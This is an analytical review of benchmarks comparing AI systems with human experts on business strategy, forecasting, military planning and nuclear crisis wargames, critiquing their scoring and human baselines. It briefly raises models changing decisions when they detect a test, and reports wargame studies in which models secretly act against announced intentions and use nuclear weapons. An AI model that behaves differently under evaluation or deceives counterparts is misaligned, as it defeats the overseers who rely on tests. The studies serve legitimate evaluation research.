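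Business students also know that their simulated company isn't real, but there's no reason to expect people and models to react to this knowledge in the same way. Testers can run the same task with and without obvious signs that it's a test and see whether the model's decisions change. If they do, the benchmark score may be a poor guide to how the model would run a real company.

### Scoring the results

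In PGG-Bench, the language model Qwen-2.5-VL-72B marks the answers. It gives each one up to five points for factual correctness, logical consistency, respect for strategic principles, prediction of consequences, and clarity and completeness, plus a bonus point for originality. The software combines these into a score out of 100, with weights that vary by task.

Machine marking is cheap and consistent, but hard to trust here. One of the tested models, Qwen 2.5 VL, is from the same family as the model that marks the answers, and language models may give higher marks to answers written in their own style. As with the boardroom memos, good prose may also raise the score, since clarity is one of the criteria. Yin and colleagues don't report how often the marking model agreed with human experts, which would be the obvious way to check whether its marks can be trusted.

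Scoring by results avoids rewarding good prose, provided that persuasive writing can't easily change the results in the simulation. Chen and colleagues criticise Vending-Bench, an earlier test in which an agent runs a vending-machine business, because a language model plays the suppliers and may reward promises that no real supplier would believe. In CEO-Bench, almost everything follows fixed rules. For example, a customer subscribes if the product's quality exceeds the minimum they would accept at that price, regardless of how persuasive a message is.

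Results still need interpretation when there are several of them. Back Bay Battery has no official winner, so Allen and McDonald combined total profit, total revenue and final-year revenue from the new technology into one score. For each outcome $j$, let $x_j$ be the result of a run, and let $\min_j$ and $\max_j$ be the lowest and highest results in the whole data set. The score is

$$C = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j=1}^{3}\frac{x_j - \min_j}{\max_j - \min_j}$$

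A run that came top on all three would score 1, and a run that came bottom on all three would score 0.

The equal weights can decide who wins. Suppose a model gets 0.9 for profit, 0.3 for revenue and 0.1 for the new technology, while a student gets 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4. The student wins by 0.47 to 0.43. If profit counted for half and the other two for a quarter each, the model would win by 0.55 to 0.48. Nobody told either of them which outcome to pursue, so the model's lower score under equal weights may reflect a different goal rather than worse strategy.

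Something like this happened in the real test. The best scores came from models of late 2024 and early 2025, including o3-mini, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored lower, although they were newer and did better on most other benchmarks. They made good profits from the old batteries but invested little in the new ones. Allen and McDonald treat this as a real weakness in handling uncertainty. Their second set of runs partly supports this view, because these models still trailed the earlier leaders when explicitly told to favour the new technology. Allen and McDonald also found the same pattern in an easier version, where the player can't lose the job. I think the weakness was real, but its size depends on weights that a board of directors might reasonably reject.

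A model's ranking also depends on which runs count. Chen and colleagues ran each model three times and ranked the models by their best run. GPT-5.6 Sol came second with $11.3 million, but the companies in its other two runs went bankrupt around day 190. If those runs count as zero, its average is about $3.8 million. The best run shows what a model can do at its best, which is relevant to safety. For someone who wants a model to run their company, the average and the bankruptcies are more relevant, because they would get only one run.

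### Adding people

Yin and colleagues recruited about 150 volunteers from "professional colleges and universities" and sorted them into three levels. The ordinary group knew some game theory but had little practical experience. The professional group consisted of experienced players who had been consistently good at several kinds of game. The elite group included national-level competitive players and people who teach military strategy. Most benchmarks have weaker human comparisons than this. But Yin and colleagues don't report how many people were in each group or what counted as consistently good. Every human score is also a group average, so the best person in the elite group presumably did better than the score shown here.

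| Part of WGSR-Bench | Best model | Ordinary people | Professionals | Elite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding the situation | 58.2 (Doubao-v1) | 79.9 for all people combined | – | – |
| Judging the opponent | 49.1 (DeepSeek R1) | 77.9 | 85.7 | 85.5 |
| Generating a policy (PGG-Bench) | 60.0 (GPT-4.1) | 45.0 | 80.7 | 92.3 |

The benchmark's best-known finding, that language models beat ordinary players but trail professional and elite ones, comes only from PGG-Bench. It holds there for only three of the four models, since Gemini 2.5 scored just 30.0. In the other two parts, every model lost to every human group by a wide margin. The models therefore did best against humans in the part where another language model did the scoring and good writing helped.

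The people who took PGG-Bench watched a slide presentation of each scenario and played several interactive rounds, in which they saw the consequences of their decisions, before writing an analysis. Yin and colleagues say that people and models faced identical scenarios, but describe no such rounds for the models. If the models had none, the extra practice may explain part of the experts' lead.

On the opponent questions, the elite group scored slightly below the professionals. The difference is too small to mean much, but a test of strategy ought to separate national-level players from experienced ones. Either these questions don't measure what makes elite players good, or the labels don't reflect skill at reading opponents. A model that scored 86 would match both groups, but that wouldn't show it can match the best strategists.

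All these models are from 2025 or earlier, so their scores shouldn't be used to describe the models of late 2026. The test is still useful and would be cheap to rerun.

The human baseline for Back Bay Battery is 249 second-year students at a leading American business school. Allen and McDonald used only each student's first attempt, which took an hour or two. The students had just taken classes on the trade-off the simulation teaches, which probably helped them. They worked at home, and nobody could check whether the later cohorts obeyed the instruction not to use ChatGPT, although their results weren't noticeably better than those of earlier cohorts. Several models beat the average student, which is far short of beating the best humans.

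CEO-Bench has no human baseline. Chen and colleagues compare the models with a simple program that keeps its prices fixed, concentrates on a few customer groups and adjusts capacity to demand. The program ended with $15.8 million. The best model, Claude Fable 5, reached $12.6 million, and 13 of the 16 models finished below the $1 million they had started with or went bankrupt. The program had an advantage because Chen and colleagues chose its settings by trying many combinations in the simulator and keeping the best, while each model started every run without knowledge from earlier runs. A human founder on a first attempt might well lose to the program too.

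The paper also reports a 50-day version, in which no tested model made a profit. It presents this as evidence that models are weak even at short-term goals. I'm less sure, because very few real start-ups make a profit in their first seven weeks.

Game Arena ranks models only against each other. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* promised more than a hundred chess matches between every pair of models. The organisers' statement quoted by the chess news site Chessdom gives at least 40 for the first list. From 40 games alone, the gap between two evenly matched models would be uncertain by about 110 Elo points either way, and from 100 games by about 70. The models had no tools and no software to check their moves, so the ratings also depend on whether a model can keep track of the board.

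By January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places on the Werewolf leaderboard in Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*. They were better at the game than the other models in the pool, but their ratings don't show how they would do against people, because adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would leave the predicted results of games between them unchanged. Connecting the ratings to human ability would require some of the models to play people with known ratings.

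### Human-normalised scores

Benchmark scores come in different units, such as dollars, points or wins. A human-normalised score converts them to a common scale by measuring how far a system has come from random play towards a chosen human. If $a$ is the AI's score, $r$ the score of a player who acts at random, and $p$ the person's score, then

$$h = \frac{a - r}{p - r}$$

Suppose a random player scores 10 on a negotiation game, a typical expert 60, the top expert 85 and the AI 70. The AI scores 60 points more than the random player, the typical expert 50 more and the top expert 75 more. The AI's gain over random play is therefore 120% of the typical expert's (60/50) and 80% of the top expert's (60/75). Both percentages are correct, but a company that reports only "120% of human expert performance" leaves out that its system scored below the best human.

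The starting point of the scale needs as much care as the human reference. Written plans like those in PGG-Bench have no natural random player to set it. Measured from zero, GPT-4.1's score of 60.0 is 133% of the ordinary group's score and 65% of the elite group's. But the lowest mark on each of the five main criteria is 1 out of 5, so a worthless answer might still earn about 20 points. Measured from 20, the model's score is 160% of the ordinary group's and 55% of the elite group's, so the same answers look further ahead of ordinary people and further behind the elite.

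Averages across games can also mislead. If an AI scores 400% on one game and 50% on each of four others, its average is 120%, though it is worse than the human at four of the five games. This happens easily when people barely beat random play at one game, because a small $p - r$ makes the fraction very large. Publishing the score for each game, or at least the median (50% here), avoids the problem.

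A score of 80% doesn't mean the AI is four-fifths as good as the top expert, because going from 70% to 85% may take far more skill than going from 10% to 70%. The scale is useful for showing whether a system is above or below a human reference, but much less useful for predicting when the system will surpass that reference.

### Leaving room above the best humans

A benchmark can show that a system is better than the best people only if it can score higher than they do. On PGG-Bench, the elite group averaged 92.3, which leaves less than eight points for anyone better. A model that was far better than every human strategist would be hard to distinguish from one that was slightly better than the elite group.

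An answer key limits how much skill a benchmark can measure. Suppose a panel of experts writes the answers to 100 questions about strategy and gets 10 of them wrong. A perfect strategist would score 90, while an expert who shared all the panel's mistakes would score 100. A system's score on such a test would therefore fall as it surpassed the best humans. The same problem can arise when a human judge or a language model marks written plans, because a plan too good for the judge to understand looks like a mistake. The only reliable way to avoid this is to play the plan out in a game or a simulator.

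Chen and colleagues loosely estimate that perfect management in CEO-Bench could end with about $2.2 billion, some 170 times the best model's result. But without human results, nobody knows whether a very good founder would finish with $5 million or $500 million. A model that reached $50 million might therefore be far above the best people or far below them.

Experienced founders could play the simulation. It has about 71 weekly rounds, so at half an hour per round, one run would take about 36 hours. At the $119 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn paid their experts, one run would cost roughly $4,300 per founder, or a little over $100,000 for 24 founders. They would need an ordinary dashboard instead of the programming interface, since otherwise the test would partly measure how well they write Python. Each founder should get at least two runs, because one good result could easily be luck.

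## Do AI systems foresee outcomes better than experts?

Real events, unlike those in a business simulation, don't follow a program that somebody wrote. In a prospective test, forecasters record their predictions before anyone knows the answers, so the answers can't have been in an AI system's training data.

### Thirty ventures on Kickstarter

Csaszar and colleagues ran a test of this kind on Kickstarter, a website where people pledge money to help bring new products to market. They took 30 American technology projects that were still raising money, each with a goal of at least $10,000. Every project launched after the tested models' training data ended. All the predictions date from 31 October to 2 November 2025.

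The forecasters read a GPT-5 summary of each project, about 500 words long, that left out the product's name, the money raised so far and the backers' comments. They then predicted which of two projects would raise more. Each of the 19 models compared every pair of projects twice, once in each order, in case it favoured the project shown first. With 30 projects, each model made 30 × 29 = 870 comparisons, and its ranking ordered the projects by number of wins.

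The 346 managers came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for research. Each judged only three pairs, and Csaszar and colleagues pooled the answers into a single ranking, so the study can't show how good the best manager was. The three investors were students or recent graduates of a highly ranked MBA programme who had worked in fields such as venture capital and investment banking. They ranked all 30 projects from printed summaries, on camera and without technology. Each earned $400, and the most accurate earned another $400.

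Csaszar and colleagues scored every ranking by its rank correlation with the actual order. If $d_i$ is the difference between a project's predicted and actual place, and $n$ is the number of projects, then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

A perfect ranking scores 1, guessing scores about 0, and a ranking in exactly the wrong order scores −1. Suppose a forecaster ranks five projects and swaps the first with the second and the fourth with the fifth. Four projects are one place off, so the squared differences add up to 4 and $\rho$ is 0.8. Eight of the ten pairs are in the right order. Another forecaster puts the best project third and moves the next two up one place each. This forecaster also gets eight pairs right, but $\rho$ is only 0.7, because squaring the differences gives more weight to the project that is two places off.

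| Forecaster | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order | Share of top-five money found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.74 | 79% | Over 83% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
| Managers, pooled | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 52% | Below 50% |

The paper gives the best human's share of correctly ordered pairs as about 60% in its introduction and discussion, but as 67% in its results section. The 67% figure is probably right, since a rank correlation of 0.45 usually corresponds to about 65%.

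The last column shows how much money a forecaster's five favourites raised, as a share of what the five most successful projects raised. The managers did far better on this measure than on correlation. The projects raised between $10 and $481,926, and two of them, a ring for controlling a computer and a modular vacuum cleaner, brought in 78% of the top five's money. The managers must have had both among their favourites, because nobody who missed either one could exceed 66%. If the goal is to back a few winners, the managers did about as well as the better models and much better than the best investor. Most of their mistakes were in ranking the mediocre projects against each other.

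### Why crowds and mixed teams did not help

Averaging two forecasters helps most when both are good and they make different mistakes. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the correlations of their scores with the outcome, and $c$ the correlation between the two sets of scores. If both sets have the same spread, the correlation of their average with the outcome is

$$\frac{r_1 + r_2}{\sqrt{2(1+c)}}$$

Gemini scored 0.74 and the best investor scored 0.45. If their rankings were unrelated, the average of the two would score 0.84. But the investors' rankings correlated with those of the top models at roughly 0.2 to 0.58. At 0.58, the formula gives 0.67, which is the figure Csaszar and colleagues found for this pair. Even the best possible weighting at that correlation would score about 0.74, the same as Gemini alone, so the investor's ranking added almost nothing to the model's.

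Groups of models had a similar problem. Most of the GPT-5 variants agreed with one another at 0.80 or more, so averaging them added little new information. An average of the three best models scored about 0.69. Only one combination of two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, did better than Gemini alone. It scored 0.77, a gain so small that it could easily be luck. The managers' crowd judgment also rested on only two or three opinions per pair, since they gave 1,038 answers about 435 pairs.

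Csaszar and colleagues tested "human-AI teams" only by averaging finished rankings. No investor saw a model's reasoning or had a chance to correct it. The researchers warn of an "augmentation trap", in which a company makes good machine forecasts worse by letting people overrule them. That warning is fair for averaging, but people who worked on the forecasts with models might do better.

### The comparison with Deep Blue

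Csaszar and colleagues compare their result with Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov. In their introduction, they say the study meets their three conditions for such a milestone: the field has recognised human experts, the machine wins under fair conditions, and nobody can easily dismiss the result as narrow or artificial.

The human experts are the weakest part of the comparison. Kasparov was the world chess champion, whereas the investors had relevant work experience but no published record of accurate forecasts. Since there were only three of them, even the best was probably well below the best in the profession. Csaszar and colleagues concede later in the paper that nobody knows who the world's best strategic evaluator is or how to identify that person. They therefore claim only that AI surpassing the best human strategists no longer seems distant, not that it has already happened.

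The conditions were fair in that everyone read the same summaries. But Csaszar and colleagues consider ranking a long list directly "error-prone", so they gave the models hundreds of pairwise choices, yet they had the investors rank the list directly. Pairwise choices would have been impractical for the investors, since 870 comparisons at the managers' pace of about five minutes each would have taken one investor more than 70 hours. The summaries also left out the pictures and videos, which may tell an experienced investor a lot about a team.

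Thirty projects are enough to distinguish a good forecaster from someone guessing, but too few to show which of two good forecasters is better. By a standard approximation, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation is about 0.51 to 0.87 for Gemini and 0.10 to 0.70 for the best investor. A test of the difference gave a p-value of 0.063, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. If the true difference is 0.29, a study would need about 70 projects to have an 80% chance of detecting it at that threshold. Gemini was also the best of 19 models on these projects, so its 0.74 probably includes some luck. The models then ranked another 26 projects, without human competitors. Their correlations were slightly lower, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and the GPT-5 variants were again among the best, so luck alone is an unlikely explanation.

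It is less clear how much strategic insight the task required. The paper lists every project's category and final total, and the eight most successful projects were all physical products, while the nine least successful were all apps, websites or other software. Ranking the 13 physical products above the 17 other projects, in random order within each group, would on average have given a correlation of 0.54 and put 69% of pairs in the right order, slightly better than the best investor. This rule was chosen with hindsight, and a fair test would apply it to new projects. Still, it suggests that beating these investors did not require deep foresight, although Gemini also did better than the rule.

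Csaszar and colleagues call Kickstarter a "fruit fly", a simple case that is easy to study. A campaign raises its money within weeks, and the amount depends on how the public reacts to a finished pitch. But a chief executive who buys a company has to merge two workforces and keep the customers, and her own decisions over several years affect whether her forecast comes true. The study is good evidence that language models can screen proposals at least as well as people with ordinary business experience. It used models from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

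### The Brier score and ForecastBench

Forecasters of world events usually state a probability instead of a ranking, and the Brier score measures how close the probabilities were to what happened. Write $p_i$ for the forecast on question $i$, and $o_i$ for the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Over $n$ questions, the score is

$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

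A lower Brier score is better. A forecaster who gives a central bank an 80% chance of cutting interest rates scores 0.04 if it does and 0.64 if it doesn't. If the true chance is 80%, she can expect to average 0.16 on such questions. If she said 60% to seem cautious, she could expect to average 0.20, so forecasters can expect the best score by stating what they believe. Always answering 50% gives 0.25.

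*ForecastBench* (2024) introduced a regularly updated benchmark made up only of questions whose answers are still unknown. It compares models with people, including superforecasters, who have outstanding forecasting records. According to *Foresight Arena* (2026), superforecasters scored 0.096 in the early results, where lower is better. The general public scored about 0.121, and the best models scored about 0.122 even when they could see what a crowd had predicted. Someone would score 0.096 by giving a 69% chance to everything that happened and a 31% chance to everything that didn't.

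The gap has since become too small to measure reliably. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Cassi's system searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several models, and uses another model to weigh their reasoning. It ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction platforms, which are often about one-off events. The institute describes the overall results as more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

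The human forecasts in this comparison date from 2024, when the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions, and it relies on a statistical adjustment to compare them with answers to newer questions. It planned a new round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are essential to their method. Good Judgment sells its own superforecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is sound. The comparison does favor people in one way, because it uses the median forecast of a group rather than an individual's.

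A bigger worry is that models may copy the market. For questions from prediction platforms, ForecastBench shows models the current market price, and Good Judgment notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters ForecastBench had tested by 11 August 2026 had beaten the market price, after allowing for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. A system can therefore match experts on these questions by repeating what thousands of traders already think. Such forecasts would be useful to a company, but not for decisions about its own secret plans, for which no market exists.

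### The Metaculus Cup and the professionals

An AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time in September 2026. The cup is a seasonal contest on the forecasting website Metaculus, in which hundreds of people and programs answer questions about events over about four months. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AIs came first, second and fifth. Jeffrey Liang built the winner in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. It beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

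The human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best forecasters. The scoring also gave the most points to whoever was closest to the truth for longest, which helps a program that can reread the news every hour. A high rank can also overstate how well an entrant did. *AI forecasting in 2026*, an overview of such comparisons, reports that one of Metaculus's own simple bots came 33rd of 1,130 in the spring cup, in the top 3%, but was also 33rd among the 54 entrants who answered more than three-quarters of the questions.

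Metaculus has a stronger human reference in its Pros, whom it chooses for their forecasting records on the site. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* compares ten of them with the ten best bots on 99 questions from early 2026. For each question, the head-to-head score depends on the probability that each team gave to what actually happened:

$$100\,\ln\frac{p_{\text{bots}}}{p_{\text{Pros}}}$$

The bots' average score against the Pros was −1.25, with a 95% range of −4.87 to 2.37, so the Pros' lead could have been luck. A year earlier, the bots' average was −20.03. For comparison, if the bots had given a 60% chance to an event that happened and the Pros had given it 75%, the bots would score about −22. The Pros had three days per question and could discuss it with one another, while the bots answered in the last hour and a half, when they could sometimes use slightly newer information.

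The bots were much closer to the Pros as a team than as individuals, probably because averaging removed more of the bots' mistakes. Individually, nine of the ten Pros finished above every bot, and Cassi's bot finished below all ten, although Cassi may have improved it before the July results on ForecastBench. The summer cup shows that the best AI systems can now beat a large field of keen amateurs. The evidence points to a near tie in the spring between these systems and the best people working together, and the systems have probably improved since.

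Some developers cite profits instead. One of the people behind Preseen, a forecasting start-up, turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. At fair odds, someone who kept betting until they reached that sum or lost everything would have about a 1 in 55,000 chance of reaching it. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* says that millions of Americans use such markets, so a few people would be likely to win very large sums even without skill. The return would be much stronger evidence of skill if it came from many independent bets rather than a few lucky ones.

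None of these contests covers the years-long horizons of most large strategic decisions. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI start-up Mantic, thinks human judgement still provides an advantage over such periods, but good AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to test this properly.

### From a forecast to a decision

Forecasters answer questions that somebody else has chosen. Those who assessed the 30 Kickstarter projects could not propose a better one. Suppose a system correctly estimates that a manufacturer's new factory would have a 30% chance of making money in Spain and a 40% chance in Poland. An employee who suggests renting a competitor's idle factory, which has a 70% chance, has contributed more to the strategy than the system, even if she is worse at estimating probabilities.

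Choosing between options also requires knowing what each one would cause. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens, and that they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Even a perfect answer to a conditional question can mislead someone who has to act. Consider 100 companies, 40 of which have just lost their largest customer:

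| Companies | Cut prices | Kept prices |
|---|---|---|
| Lost their largest customer | 12 of 30 fail | 5 of 10 fail |
| Kept their largest customer | 1 of 10 fails | 5 of 50 fail |
| All | 13 of 40 fail (33%) | 10 of 60 fail (17%) |

A forecaster who says that companies that cut prices are twice as likely to fail is right, but they fail more often because most of them were already in trouble. If the companies in each row are otherwise alike, cutting prices lowers the risk of failure from 50% to 40% for those that lost their largest customer and makes no difference to the rest. A chief executive whose company had lost its largest customer would, if she relied on the forecast, reject a policy that could save it.

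Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with Preseen, suggests that using forecasts may now be harder than producing them, partly because acting on a forecast changes what others do. For example, an airline might learn that a competitor has only a 10% chance of opening a rival route next year, feel safe, and raise its fares by a fifth. The higher fares then make the route worth opening. The 10% may have been an excellent estimate of what would happen if fares stayed the same.

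The same thing can happen when competitors have equally good forecasts. Suppose a company's AI system correctly predicts that a start-up will be worth $500 million, while everyone else expects $400 million. The company can buy it for a little over $400 million and make a large profit. If two rivals have the same system, the bidding will approach $500 million and the profit will nearly disappear, although the forecast is as accurate as before. Similarly, Csaszar and colleagues expect the advantage to move from forecasts to private data and the ability to act on them. They say it is important for future tests to include situations in which competitors and regulators react.

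## What do tests in military planning and crisis games show?

War is the extreme case of planning against opponents who react, and armed forces already rehearse it in exercises and wargames. In some recent trials, AI tools and military staff work on the same planning problems, and their plans are graded. In others, language models play national leaders in a crisis, and researchers record what the models do.

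### The DASH-3 experiment

In Las Vegas in September 2025, the US Air Force held its third Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) experiment. Six companies and an Air Force team brought AI tools, and military personnel from the United States, Canada and Britain took part. Each problem called for "courses of action", which are sequences of steps to carry out a commander's intent. One problem was to plan an airstrike, and another was to protect a disabled, drifting Navy vessel.

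In *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an official Air Force article, Henley reports that AI tools produced plans up to 90% faster than traditional methods. The best tool's plans were 97% "viable and tactically valid". People typically took around 19 minutes, and only 48% of their plans met that standard.

Henley doesn't name the people who judged the plans. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), the Air Force did, so the judge was a service that wants to use such tools. Neither account mentions blind judging. A plan that arrives in under a minute is easy to recognise as a machine's unless someone delays its delivery to the judges.

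Both accounts also omit the number of plans, but a small sample alone probably wouldn't explain such a large gap. If people had produced 25 plans and 12 had passed, the 95% confidence interval for their true pass rate would be about 30% to 67%, still far below 97%. A small number of problems would be a bigger concern, because an error in how a tool handled one problem could make many of its plans wrong at once. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that in the previous experiment, DASH-2, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems, or about 300 per problem. With so many plans per problem, a near-perfect score on thousands of plans might reflect only 20 separate successes.

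There is no evidence that the human planners were the best available. Most had trained for air operations, but the problems also involved other domains, such as the sea. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, told Breaking Defense that the Air Force had deliberately taken people outside their normal training, given them an hour and put them under stress. Both sides received about 20 pages of briefing documents, and the people often forgot parts of them. The company behind the 97% tool had converted all the spreadsheets and narratives into a format its software could process.

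Remembering everything under pressure is a real advantage, since officers in a war will also face unfamiliar problems. But 97% was the result for the best of several tools, while 48% was typical for people, so the best human team might have done much better. In DASH-2, the software was only about as accurate as people, though it worked about 400 times faster, according to Breaking Defense (2025). The tools may have improved between the two experiments, or the later problems may have suited the people less.

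The viability rate also doesn't measure how good the viable plans were, and a commander carries out only one plan. If a staff offers three plans, each with an independent 48% chance of being viable, at least one is viable 86% of the time, which may be enough if the commander can tell which one it is. A tool with a 97% pass rate could still be the worse adviser if its plans were acceptable but none was very good. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, told Henley that some of the AI's outputs were "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on. Henley gives no score for plans that people developed from AI outputs, so it is unclear whether people and tools together did better than the best tool alone.

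Ohlund does not claim that the tools achieved superhuman strategy. He said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan. DASH-3 is decent evidence that a well-prepared tool can draft acceptable tactical options faster than ordinary officers working on unfamiliar problems. It provides very little evidence about how the tools compare with the best military planners, and the proposals were assessed without an enemy trying to defeat them.

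### The Mindgame tournament

*Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament* (Harper, 2026) describes a Marine Corps tournament in which people will play online against an AI system in Command Professional Edition, a detailed simulation of modern combat. The tournament is due to run from 1 December 2026 to 1 April 2027, so there are no results yet. The AI's developer, Strategy Robot, uses computational game theory, and the Marine Corps says the system will adjust its strategy during a game instead of following a script.

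MeriTalk's *Marine Corps’ New ‘Fight Club’ Pits Humans Against AI* describes a contest with two scenarios, a battle between two carrier strike groups and one with a drone swarm. Service members, government civilians, defence contractors and allied personnel may apply, and people who already know the software get preference. To qualify for the final standings, a player must complete at least five games in each scenario. The organisers then average the player's five highest scores in each scenario and combine the two averages.

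This scoring rewards playing more games. If a player's scores vary around a personal average with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best five out of 20 games will average about 12 points above it. Someone who typically scores 60 could therefore reach 72 by playing 20 games and beat someone who typically scores 70 but plays only five. That is a reasonable way to get Marines to practise, but comparing the winners' published scores with the AI's average would make the people look better than they are. The standings rank the players against one another, and MeriTalk mentions no rule for deciding whether people or the machine did better.

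The game records could be more informative than the standings. Players may face the AI many times, and after each game they can ask a language model what went wrong. If the AI has a weakness like the one in the Go program KataGo, several months of this should give people a fair chance to find it. The organisers could then have the top finishers play a new series against the AI, with every game counting, to judge whether it is better than the best players. Even a clear win for the AI would show only that it is better at fighting two kinds of battle inside a simulator, where the software already has data on what every missile can do.

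### What language models do in a crisis

Crisis simulations involve larger decisions, such as whether to fight at all. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had eight copies of one language model each run an imaginary country for 14 simulated days. Each day the copies chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade agreements to nuclear strikes. The models tested were from 2023, so the results are out of date, but later studies built on the method.

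They sorted the actions into six levels of severity, numbered $x = 1$ (de-escalation) to $x = 6$ (nuclear), and scored each action as

$$2^x - 4$$

A conciliatory action scores −2, posturing scores 4, and a nuclear strike scores 60. None of the five models brought the score down significantly over the 14 days in any scenario. In the scenario without an initial conflict, nuclear strikes made up 0.21% of GPT-3.5's actions, or an average of 1.2 strikes per game, since the eight countries together took more than 500 actions in each game. GPT-4 and Claude 2 launched none. A version of GPT-4 without the usual training in following instructions and avoiding harm launched about 20 per game.

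The score measures how severe a country's actions are, not how good its judgement is. A country that mobilises its army and deters an invasion scores higher than one that does nothing and loses its capital. Rivera and colleagues call their results a proof of concept, and they did not have people play the same game.

For *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues recruited 214 national security experts, organised them into 48 teams and gave them a fictional crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. The teams advised the president in two rounds, with 21 possible actions in all. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game separately, so no model faced a human team.

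The models behaved like the experts in some ways but not in others. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more inclined than the experts to let a new AI weapon choose targets automatically, but all three models were also more inclined to hold fire unless fired upon. In the simulated discussions, the advisers rarely disagreed. Telling a model that the advisers were all strict pacifists, or all aggressive sociopaths, did not significantly change its choices.

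These results don't show whether the experts or the models chose better. Lamparth and colleagues designed the game so that there was no best action, and they leave open whether people or models would make fewer errors. They also told the models to imitate human teams accurately, rather than to give the best possible advice. One of their results shows that resemblance to experts is a poor measure of skill. GPT-3.5, the oldest and weakest of the three models, resembled the experts most. It chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as they did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o.

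Measuring how a system's behaviour differs from that of generals is not enough to detect superhuman strategy, because both a reckless system and one that out-planned every general would probably behave differently from them. The measurement is still useful because a government needs to know how a model tends to behave before taking its advice. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) continues this line of work by evaluating models' "tendencies" in scenarios about escalation, proliferation and arms control.

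### Nuclear use in 95% of games

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 two-player games as leaders of nuclear-armed powers. Each turn, each side predicted the other's next move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games. The exception, a game between two copies of GPT-5.2, lasted 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling.

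Full strategic nuclear war was much rarer. It occurred three times, and only Gemini chose it deliberately. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose severe escalation, and a rule that occasionally replaced a player's action with a more extreme one, to represent accidents and miscommunication, turned it into full nuclear war. But no model made even a minimal concession, although eight of the 30 options were concessions.

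Deadlines seemed to change the models' play greatly. In games against the other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four without a deadline but won six of eight with one. Claude won all six without a deadline but only two of six with one. Payne notes that each deadline was part of a particular scenario, so other features of those scenarios might explain part of the change.

These wins and losses are some evidence of how well the models played, at least relative to each other. The study also contains moves that would be mistakes under almost any goal. In one 12-turn game, Claude was far ahead on turn 11 and took GPT-5.2's failure to carry out a nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then escalated and won outright. But because the study had no human players, we can't tell whether a general or a diplomat would have read the situation better.

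Whether the nuclear strikes were mistakes depends on the players' goal. Payne assumes that players should want their state to be secure, but says that the code didn't make this explicit. The rules did award victory for gaining territory, so a player who is losing on the last turn has nothing further to lose, because the game ends before the consequences of a strike are felt. A nuclear strike could then be the best move in the game even if it would be catastrophic for the country. Real leaders have avoided using nuclear weapons since 1945, but they have never played this game, and people who know that a war is imaginary may also be more willing to use such weapons.

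### The model or the game?

League and Dawson (2026) expected to see the same thing in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, but at first they didn't. Their AI players led two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, with an old border dispute. In the first version, the players set their own agendas and avoided war, though they did stage nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without the demonstrations. In the third version, Red had the explicit objective of resolving the dispute on its own terms, which led to nuclear use.

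They suggest that the game's objective, rather than the model's disposition, may cause the escalation. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie had blamed training data, which they say is full of writing about coercion and deterrence and has relatively little about de-escalation. Both explanations could be partly right. A model might stay peaceful until someone gives it a goal that conflicts with a rival's, and then pursue that goal using the methods most common in its training data.

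League and Dawson say their few runs can't settle the matter. Their set-up also differed from Payne's in at least two ways: the first two versions specified no goals, and players wrote moves in their own words instead of choosing from a menu.

| | Moves in the players' own words | Moves from a menu |
|---|---|---|
| No objective given | League and Dawson's first two versions: no war | Neither study |
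| Objective or victory conditions given | League and Dawson's third version: nuclear use | Payne: tactical nuclear use in 95% of games |

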